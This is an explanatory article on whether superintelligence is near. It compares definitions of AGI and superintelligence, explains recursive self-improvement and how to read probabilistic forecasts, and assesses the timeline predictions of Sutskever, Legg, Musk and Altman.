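# Is superintelligence near? What AI company insiders and other experts have predicted, and how far to believe them

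## What do people mean when they say superintelligence is near?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), which describes a mind that outdoes human thinking by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

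Several people who build AI have said that superintelligence, or something on the way to it, may be only years off. They include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; Sam Altman, who runs it; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Their statements are hard to compare because they are predicting different kinds of AI, and some are much more careful than others about dates and odds.

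### The terms, from the lowest bar to the highest

The best-known lower bar is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of cognitive work humans can do. This definition doesn't specify which humans, so Legg distinguishes between minimal and full AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two more terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Surveys of AI researchers, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), use another term, high-level machine intelligence.

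| Term | What the AI must be able to do | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people can typically do | Legg, in The Decoder |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI research, so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Full AGI | The whole range of human cognition, including feats such as a new scientific theory or a symphony | Legg, in The Decoder |
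| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, better than the top human experts | Lifland and colleagues |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Practically every cognitive task, far better than the best humans | Bostrom, in *AI as IA* |

The order is clear at the two ends but less certain in the middle. SAR is hard to place because it concerns a single profession, so an AI could run a company's whole research programme and still fail at routine office tasks. HLMI ranks high because "every task", read literally, includes physical work such as wiring a house, and the machine must also do it more cheaply than an electrician. An AI could therefore meet Bostrom's definition while robots were still too clumsy or too expensive for HLMI. A survey date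 for HLMI and an executive's date for superintelligence are estimates of different things, though people often compare them.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on how far above humans an AI must be. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg, sets a much higher bar. It reserves the word for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so in a tenth of the time or less. It places an AI that only matched human experts across the board somewhere between AGI and ASI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" much more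 broadly, for SAR and TED-AI as well, and notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "different people are talking about different things".

Terms for AI below superintelligence are used just as inconsistently. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full AGI" as top expert level at essentially everything, which is close to TED-AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) defined HLMI as the ability to do most human professions about as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than later surveys set for the same term. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses AGI to mean a system with the full breadth of human cognition, and has suggested an "Einstein Test" for it, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, both said in September 2026 that AGI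 was already here, but neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Huang and Hassabis could therefore agree on what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) tries to clear this up by grading systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. The scheme is sensible, but most public predictions don't use it.

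### Recursive self-improvement

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might expect superintelligence in 2029 or in 2060. Much of that difference comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026), and called the result an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how the loop would work in a present-day AI company. AI systems that get better at research would amount to extra researchers, and the larger workforce would then build systems that enlarge it again.

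A company can run as many copies of an AGI as its computers allow, each working faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues think this alone could plausibly speed up research, even if the AGI is no better a researcher than the people it joins. An AI can also help improve its successor without rewriting its own code, by generating the data on which the successor trains, which they think is plausibly happening already.

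The computing power and algorithms behind AI would keep improving for a while even without any such loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in what they call effective compute. At that rate, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in three years.

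Whether the loop explodes or fizzles depends on whether each round takes less time than the one before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … never reaches 24 months, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as long as the one before, because the easy discoveries are made first, ten doublings take 113 years. Hardly anyone thinks the first series could run for ever, since chips and electricity are finite, but a handful of quick doublings might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence.

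In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from SAR to superintelligence depends on how fast the AI's "research taste" improves compared with how fast good experiments become harder to find. Research taste is the AI's judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The step takes a few months in the group's fastest simulations, but in the slowest, the loop of AI improving AI dies out and has to wait for more computing power.

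People who expect a longer gap mostly point to things that extra thinking cannot speed up. A digital researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish, and someone still has to manufacture the chips. Training data may run short. Developers also face what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. To improve an AI, they need a fast and reliable way to grade its work, and nobody yet has one for general work above human level. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics. He has long argued that limits of this sort prevent runaway improvement. Governments or companies might also slow progress on purpose.

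Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be fast by historical standards but not an intelligence explosion. The surveyed researchers expect even slower progress, with median estimates of a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a 60% chance after thirty years.

The argument for the loop seems sound as far as it goes, and weak forms of it are already running. But nobody has a good measurement of the ratio between one doubling time and the next. Genewein and colleagues concede that the competing growth rates are hard to measure at the onset, when forecasters would most like to know them. So a predicted date for AGI is little help in dating superintelligence unless the forecaster also estimates the time between the two.

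### What a usable prediction contains

A prediction that someone could later check has an event, a date and a probability. Often it needs a condition as well.

Most of the confusion comes from which event is being forecast. "Time until superintelligence" can mean the time until a system exists in a laboratory, until it changes the physical world, or until humans can no longer alter the course of events, and Mowshowitz lists several more. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, since a machine that could replace accountants might exist for years before firms used it. When they asked about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date by which researchers gave even odds was almost seventy years later, although the two events look nearly the same.

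Many forecasts come with conditions that are easy to overlook. Lifland and colleagues attach "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" to their main forecast. If a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 35%. A newspaper that prints 60% without the condition overstates the forecaster's overall estimate by 25 percentage points.

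When a forecaster gives a single year, it also matters how they chose it from the range of possible dates. The invented distribution below has only six possible dates for the arrival of superintelligence, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2031 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
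| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the first year by which the running total reaches 50%, is 2031. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, falls in late 2037. All three describe the same beliefs, so a person who holds them can truthfully say "2028 is the most likely year" while thinking there is a 75% chance that it will take longer. The mean is the least useful of the three because remote possibilities can change it so much. Moving the last row from 2080 to 2180 would raise the mean by ten years without changing the median, and if that row said "never", the mean could not be calculated.

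News coverage of the *AI 2027* scenario shows this mix-up. The scenario was named after a year that its authors considered one of the most likely, as Eli Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time it was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, published a new model months later, the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared 2027 with a mid-range output of the new model and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but by less than the comparison suggested, and the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

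On July 30, 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that "developing superintelligence is now in sight." It is hard to think of anything that could prove this wrong, because superintelligence could still be "in sight" in 2040 even if nobody has built it by then. Zuckerberg added that the rest of the decade would probably be "decisive" for the path the technology takes, but that is no easier to check. A testable version would be something like "there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI will far outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task".

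Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in November 2026 that there was a 35–65% chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028. This forecast has a defined event and a deadline. Neither outcome would refute a forecast near 50%, but the outcome would favour some forecasters over others. One common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If TED-AI arrives in time, 65% scores 0.12 and 35% scores 0.42, and if it does not, the scores swap. Over many forecasts, careless forecasters get worse scores. People could still disagree about whether a given system beats top experts at "virtually" everything. One way to settle this, from Legg's proposal for minimal AGI, is to give teams of people full access to the system and see whether they find any weak points in months of searching.

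### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who leads, works at or recently left a company building the most advanced AI models. Huang is a borderline case, since Nvidia mainly sells the chips those companies depend on.

The head of a company sees the most, including unreleased models, budgets and plans for the next training run, but also has investors to persuade and researchers to recruit. Zuckerberg's letter appeared during a hiring drive in which Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, as VentureBeat reported. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had told staff much the same thing in a memo announcing a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Fortune (2025) obtained. The match between the private and public messages is only mild evidence of sincerity, because a memo to staff in the middle of a reorganisation is also meant to persuade.

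Staff researchers have less reason than a chief executive to pitch to investors, and they may have seen results firsthand that the chief executive knows only from a presentation. But they have a narrow view of the company, are bound by confidentiality rules, and often own shares in it. People who think AI will soon transform the world are presumably keener than most to take these jobs, so agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems.

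Former employees can usually speak more freely, though some still hold shares or are bound by confidentiality. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they may also have taken up a cause. Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, left calling for more openness from AI companies, and now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy recommendations. That background gives Kokotajlo knowledge few outsiders have of how advanced AI was planned for, but it covers only one company and is now some years old.

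## What have Sutskever, Legg and Musk actually predicted?

Sutskever, Legg and Musk have made very different forecasts, though journalists often cite them together as insiders who think superintelligence is near. In late 2025, Sutskever gave a range of 2030 to 2045. Legg's well-known date of 2028 is for minimal AGI, a much lower bar, and he treats the timing of superintelligence as an open question. Of the three, only Musk keeps predicting something like superintelligence soon, and he has pushed his dates back as they approached.

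### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In May 2023 he, Altman and Brockman wrote in a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Two months later Sutskever and a colleague, Jan Leike, launched a team at OpenAI to work out how to control superintelligent AI. They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive before the end of the decade.

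"Conceivable" and "could" are weak words, and someone who put the chance at 5% could have signed both posts. Sutskever and Leike gave the new team only four years, which is a better clue to what Sutskever believed. They would probably have allowed more time if they had expected superintelligence in 2060.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. The founders said superintelligence was "within reach" and, as Fortune (2024) reported, called it their "entire product road map". They gave no date, so their claim is as hard to check as Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight".

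In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, Sutskever gave a rough timeline for a different event, AI doing everything that people can do. He said it might take three years, five, or maybe ten, The Decoder reported. He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to learn whatever a person can. That is a reason to think such an AI is possible, but it doesn't support his timeline or any other.

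Sutskever's most quoted forecast comes from Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on November 25, 2025. Patel asked how long it would take to get a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever replied, "I think like 5 to 20," and agreed that he meant years.

He gave no probability for the range, so his median estimate is hard to infer. If he meant something like an 80% interval, with delays more likely to be long than short, the median would be about ten years, or 2035. The halfway point of the range is 12.5 years, or 2038. If 5 and 20 years are the shortest and longest times he finds plausible, his median could be anywhere between them.

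Sutskever also means something unusual by superintelligence. He thinks the term AGI has misled people, since even humans don't meet the usual definition. They lack most of the world's knowledge and rely on learning instead. The superintelligence he has in mind would start out like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little. Its owners would send copies to learn on the job as programmers or doctors. At first it would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. It might meet that definition later because, as Patel pointed out, copies could merge what they had learned, which humans cannot do. Someone could therefore announce Sutskever's learner in 2031 while Bostrom's superintelligence was still years away.

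#### Why he thinks something is missing

Sutskever told Patel that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". They apply much less of what they learn to situations that differ from their training. He sees this in the gap between models' test scores and their economic usefulness. A model that passes hard programming tests might fix one bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

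He blames part of this on how companies train models. A model first learns from an enormous body of text (pre-training), then practises on tasks that it gets a score for (reinforcement learning). Researchers choose those tasks, and Sutskever suspects that, without quite meaning to, they pick ones that resemble the tests on which they want the next model to do well. He compares models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique, though he thinks models are an even more extreme case. Another student who practises for only 100 hours also does well, and probably goes on to have the better career.

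Sutskever accepts that people have a head start in vision and movement, because evolution shaped their eyes and limbs over hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from comparatively few examples. He concludes that humans have a better way of learning and that engineers could probably build something like it, though this may be harder if neurons do more computing than researchers think.

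Part of the human advantage may be what researchers call a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles but took hours to decide which socks to wear, so perhaps emotions act as a value function in people. Sutskever thinks a value function would save models a lot of computing, but that they could reach the same results more slowly without one.

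This is why he expects progress to depend more on research than on scaling, or making the same kind of model bigger with more data and computing power. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, since they knew that a bigger model would be better. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Some of the most important ideas needed little hardware at first. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

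Patel was not fully convinced, because the transformer became the standard only after people had tried it on larger and larger machines. A laboratory with 50 ideas and few chips might not know which one to back. SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that other companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He thought SSI had enough computing power to prove that its ideas were right.

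SSI has since obtained much more. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that gives it access to Nvidia's newest machines (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*). Nvidia also invested in SSI, and the two companies expect SSI's computing power to grow roughly tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion. The Nvidia deal might mean that Sutskever underestimated how much computing power his research would need, or that SSI's small experiments had worked. Either way, it is hard to infer a date for superintelligence from it.

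#### How much the range is worth

Sutskever's argument about generalisation is a good one, but it doesn't support his range of 5 to 20 years. Even if he is right about everything above, researchers still need a discovery, and knowing what is missing doesn't show whether they will find it in five years or fifty. Sutskever told Patel that he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them. Those opinions may be the real basis for the range, but outsiders can't check them. He offered no evidence for either end of the range, so readers have only his judgment to go on, which deserves some weight because he was early and right about deep learning.

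Many people took the interview to mean that scaling had stopped improving AI models. Within days, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep improving them and progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because he had told Patel that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". When Patel asked what "stalling out" would look like, Sutskever answered without objecting to the phrase.

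The corrected claim is harder to test, because it is compatible with both better models and any remaining weaknesses. Models have improved a great deal since his 2025 example of the two bugs, but he predicted that they would. The strongest evidence against him would be a model built by scaling up current methods that learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee.

Sutskever also made predictions that people can check sooner, and that don't depend on the 5-to-20-year range being right. He expects AI companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems start to feel powerful. He also expects fierce competitors to work together on safety, and governments and the public to want to do something.

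The early end of Sutskever's forecasts has hardly moved. It was before 2030 in the OpenAI announcement, 2028 in the Toronto speech and 2030 in the interview. The late end has moved from 2033 to 2035 to 2045. The forecasts are about different events, so the comparison is rough, but he seems to have become less certain. He also told Patel that SSI might abandon its plan to go straight for superintelligence "if timelines turned out to be long, which they might".

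### Shane Legg

Legg has given almost the same date for about 25 years. In December 2009, when he was a neuroscience researcher in London and had not yet co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out a probability distribution, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the chance of a later arrival raised the average to 2028.

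| Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 |
| 2011, in an interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Log-normal distribution, mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
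| December 2025 | Full AGI | Within a decade |

Both forecasts from 2011 assume that nothing like a nuclear war gets in the way.

#### The log-normal forecast

A log-normal distribution is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the waiting time. It suits this kind of forecast because a wait can't be shorter than zero but can drag on for decades, so the curve rises steeply and then has a long tail. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then:

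- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Any two of these determine the third, because median³ = mode × mean². Legg's mode is 14 years after 2011 and his mean is 17 years after. The median is therefore the cube root of 14 × 17² = 4,046, or about 16 years, which puts it in 2027.

Legg now describes his forecast as a 50% chance by 2028 and says it has been on his blog since 2009. The 2009 post gives a mode and a mean but no median, which would be the 50% date. His recollection is still close, because the median it implies is 2027 and he gave 2028 as his 50% date in the 2011 interview.

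The two 2011 forecasts differ much more on how late AGI could be. The log-normal curve, with σ of about 0.36, puts the 90% date at 2036, while Legg said 2050 in the interview. The interview probably gives a better idea of how unsure he was, although the curve looks more exact.

#### His reasons, and an early objection

In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from October 2023, Legg traced his date to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn make it worth paying for more data and computing power. Legg worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible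 to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and guessed that AGI would start to come within reach then.

That part came true, and Legg predicted it before most AI researchers took the idea seriously. He was less accurate about the details. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020, but the first to do so on the standard test arrived in 2022. He also hoped that the study of the brain would guide the design of AGI, with methods such as deep belief networks (an early kind of neural network) playing the role of the cortex, but the transformer became the dominant method instead. His forecast seems to have depended on the growth curves, so it could still be right even if he was wrong about the method.

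In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote on the future of AI, asked how Legg could be 90% confident of a window of only 18 years when equally clever and well-informed people gave very different dates. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, machine learning and trends in computing, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates. He admitted "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he had asked. Shulman's objection still stands, and the wider range Legg gave in 2011 better reflects the disagreement among experts.

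#### The proto-AGI forecast

At the end of 2011, Legg added a shorter-term prediction that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and would have learned nearly all of these abilities instead of having programmers write them in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had separate systems that could learn each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. The system usually cited as the first to do so is Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022. The same network could play video games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It came more than two years late and fell a little short of Legg's description because it couldn't process sound. That is close for a forecast made before the deep-learning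 boom, though this single case is some evidence that Legg's predicted dates tend to be slightly too early.

#### The restatements and the test

Legg repeated the date to Patel in 2023 and said he would not be surprised if AGI took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems. He joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he was wrong, though he had only given it a 50% chance. At the time he thought models lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He expected that adding it would require a change in their design, since models could use recent text or learn patterns slowly in training but could not learn something quickly and retain it.

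Two years later, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he told the presenter Hannah Fry that minimal AGI might be one year away or five, but was probably about two years away. He said models were already far better than people at languages and general knowledge, but still poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about images. A model might misjudge which of two cars was bigger because one was further away, or fail to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses, but expected a long tail of similar ones.

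His test is so strict because of that tail. The AI would first face perhaps thousands of tasks on which researchers know how well people typically do, and would fail the test if it failed any of them. A team, which could look inside the system, would then spend a month or two trying to find an ordinary cognitive task it couldn't do. If they found one, the AI would fail. Legg had described a looser version to Patel in 2023. The test makes his prediction one of the easier forecasts to check, though people would still argue over what counts as typical.

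People who repeat the forecast as "AGI by 2028" tend to leave out both the 50% and the word "minimal". Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which means around 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He doesn't expect minimal AGI to transform the world by itself, because it would match a typical person, not Mozart or Einstein. For the next few years he expects uneven change, such as 20 software engineers with advanced tools doing work that used to take 100, while plumbers' jobs stay fairly safe.

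#### Why an unchanged 50% is a bolder forecast

In December 2025, Fry asked Legg whether he still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50-50, and he said yes. Most of the time between his original forecast and 2028 had already passed.

About 43% of the probability in Legg's 2011 curve lies before 2026. AGI had not arrived by then, and removing that part leaves about a 24% chance of AGI by 2028 if that means the start of the year, or 35% if it means the end. So the old curve no longer gives 50%. Either Legg has grown more confident because of what he has seen of AI since, or minimal AGI is an easier target than the human-level AGI he had in mind in 2011. In both cases, the fact that he has long predicted 2028 supports the 50% less than it seems to.

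#### What he says about superintelligence

Legg is sure that AI can go far beyond human intelligence, and he told Fry about the advantages a data centre has over a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre might use 200 megawatts, roughly ten million times as much. A brain sends signals at around 100 to 200 hertz, while a data centre's channels might run at 10 billion hertz, up to a hundred million times the frequency. Signals move at about 30 metres per second in a brain and at the speed of light in a data centre, roughly ten million times as fast. A data centre can also weigh about a million times as much as a brain.

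These figures make it hard to believe that human intelligence is the upper limit. But they don't measure intelligence, and they can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive, since a data centre that runs the wrong algorithm gains little from fast signals. Most of them would have been much the same in 2009. Legg doesn't claim that they settle the timing. He asked whether the step from full AGI to superintelligence would happen "quickly, slowly, never", and mentioned a decade or two as a possibility without choosing an answer. In the 2011 interview he had said that improvement beyond human level could be very fast or could turn out to be impossible, and that nobody knew.

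He also told Fry that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had serious problems. Citing Legg for superintelligence by 2028 misapplies his date, which was for a milestone two steps earlier.

### Elon Musk

Musk has made many more forecasts than Sutskever or Legg, but has explained them less. Since 2024 he has mostly predicted when AI will be smarter than any one human and when it will be smarter than all humans combined.

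| When and where | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, *New York Times* | Before July 2025, for AI "vastly smarter than humans" | No date |
| March 2024, on X | 2025 | By 2029 |
| April 2024, interview with the investor Nicolai Tangen | Around the end of 2025, or within two years | Within five years, so by spring 2029 |
| December 2024, on X | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, and almost certainly by 2030 |
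| January 2026, World Economic Forum in Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

The first row doesn't quite fit either column. Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, lists this under AGI, but "vastly smarter" sounds more like superintelligence. People who quote the line tend to leave out what Musk said next, which was that this did not mean everything would go to hell in five years, only that things would get unstable or weird.

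#### How far the dates have moved

Throughout 2024, Musk's date for AI smarter than any one human was the end of 2025. By January 2026 that date had passed, and he moved it to the end of 2026. It had slipped 12 months in the 21 months since the Tangen interview. His outer limit moved 20 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027, nearly as much time as had passed since the interview.

Musk first moved his date for AI smarter than all humans combined from 2029 to perhaps 2027 or 2028, and then to 2030 or 2031. The second change added about three years in 13 months. In December 2024 he had also put the probability of reaching this threshold by 2030 at around 100%. Someone who really was that certain should need overwhelming evidence to allow for 2031, and Musk offered none in Davos.

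Musk's predicted dates have not all receded at the same speed. He pointed to 2025 in 2020 and again almost four years later, in 2024. The later prediction was less ambitious, though, because it was for AI smarter than any single human rather than AI "vastly smarter than humans".

#### What the thresholds mean

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and Boys Who Cried AI both count Musk's forecast for 2025 as a miss, the second on the grounds that by 2025 no AI had surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That is a sensible reading, but Musk wrote only that AI would probably be "smarter". By 2025 models had more knowledge than any one person and beat most people at mathematics, but they still made mistakes that a child would not. Musk was clearly wrong under Legg's test, which an AI fails if it has a single gap, though a looser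 test might have let him claim success.

The prediction he made in Davos is vague in the same way. It can't be clearly wrong until the end of 2027, and even then people will probably disagree about what he meant.

"Smarter than all humans combined" is worse, because it has two meanings. It could mean that all AI systems together do more thinking than eight billion people. Enough copies of a fairly ordinary model might manage that, given the chips and electricity to run them. Or it could mean that one AI could solve problems that all of humanity, working together, could not. That would go well beyond the usual definitions of superintelligence, including the DeepMind paper's bar of beating tens of thousands of experts. In the Tangen interview Musk talked about the total amount of computing, which suggests the first meaning. If so, the forecast is mainly about how many chips companies can build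 and power, and it could come true without superintelligence having arrived.

Musk mostly bases his predictions on how fast AI is improving and computing power is growing. The obstacles he names are practical ones, a shortage of chips in 2024 and of electrical power more recently. He doesn't give an argument like Sutskever's about how models learn, or a probability distribution like Legg's.

#### The self-driving record

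Musk has been forecasting the arrival of self-driving Teslas for much longer, and these predictions are easier to grade.

| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Target |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years, so late 2017 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
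| July 2025 | Robotaxi service for about half of the US population | End of 2025 |

Musk missed all four targets. Tesla's first robotaxi passengers rode in June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Between December 2015 and April 2019, a little over three years, Musk pushed his target back about three years, from late 2017 to 2020. He has pushed back the latest date in his forecast for AI smarter than any one human at about the same rate.

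One could adjust Musk's AI dates for this. The 2015 forecast was for two years, and even a small, supervised service took nine and a half, nearly five times as long. Stretching the Davos forecasts by the same factor would put AI smarter than any one human between about 2030 and 2035, and AI smarter than all humans combined at around 2050. But the factor comes from a single product, and a different starting forecast would give a different factor, so the calculation mostly shows how much his dates change once a reader allows for his record.

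The comparison may also be too harsh on the AI forecasts. A self-driving car has to be safe enough to trust with strangers' lives, and the company has to satisfy regulators and build a fleet. A laboratory could develop an AI smarter than any human without doing any of that. Musk was also wrong partly about Tesla rather than about the technology, which a rival got working first. Waymo, which uses more sensors and detailed maps, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in a small area near Phoenix in October 2020, the year for which Musk had promised his million robotaxis.

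The two cases are most alike in their long tail of unusual situations. For years Teslas drove well most of the time, but the remaining errors took much longer to fix than Musk expected. Legg and Sutskever similarly describe language models that do brilliantly on hard tests and then fail at something simple. If such failures are what limits AI, the self-driving record is relevant to forecasts of AI that must do everything well. It is much less relevant to AI research, where a system can be useful despite its mistakes if somebody catches them. The record also doesn't make superintelligence unlikely in the 2030s, because a forecaster whose dates are always too early can still be right that the technology will arrive.

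## What do the other heads of AI companies and laboratories expect?

Most of the other laboratory heads who give dates expect AI to match or beat human experts between 2027 and 2029. They are much vaguer about superintelligence. Only Sam Altman has given a date for general superintelligence under that name, and the prediction he made in 2024 is loose enough to cover most of the 2030s. In late 2026 several of them began arguing for limits on the technology, which makes their dates harder to interpret.

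### Sam Altman

Altman made his best-known forecast on his blog in September 2024: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). He added that it might take longer, but he was confident of getting there. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had earlier described superintelligence as AI "vastly smarter than humans", so he probably meant something close to Bostrom's definition.

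Counting in days makes the forecast sound more exact than it is. Two thousand days after the post is March 2030, 3,000 days is December 2032, and 5,000 days is June 2038. Altman also said only that this was possible, so he would not have been wrong even if superintelligence arrived in 2050.

Altman sounded surer in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He thought 2025 had brought agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) capable of real cognitive work. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but gave no year for superintelligence.

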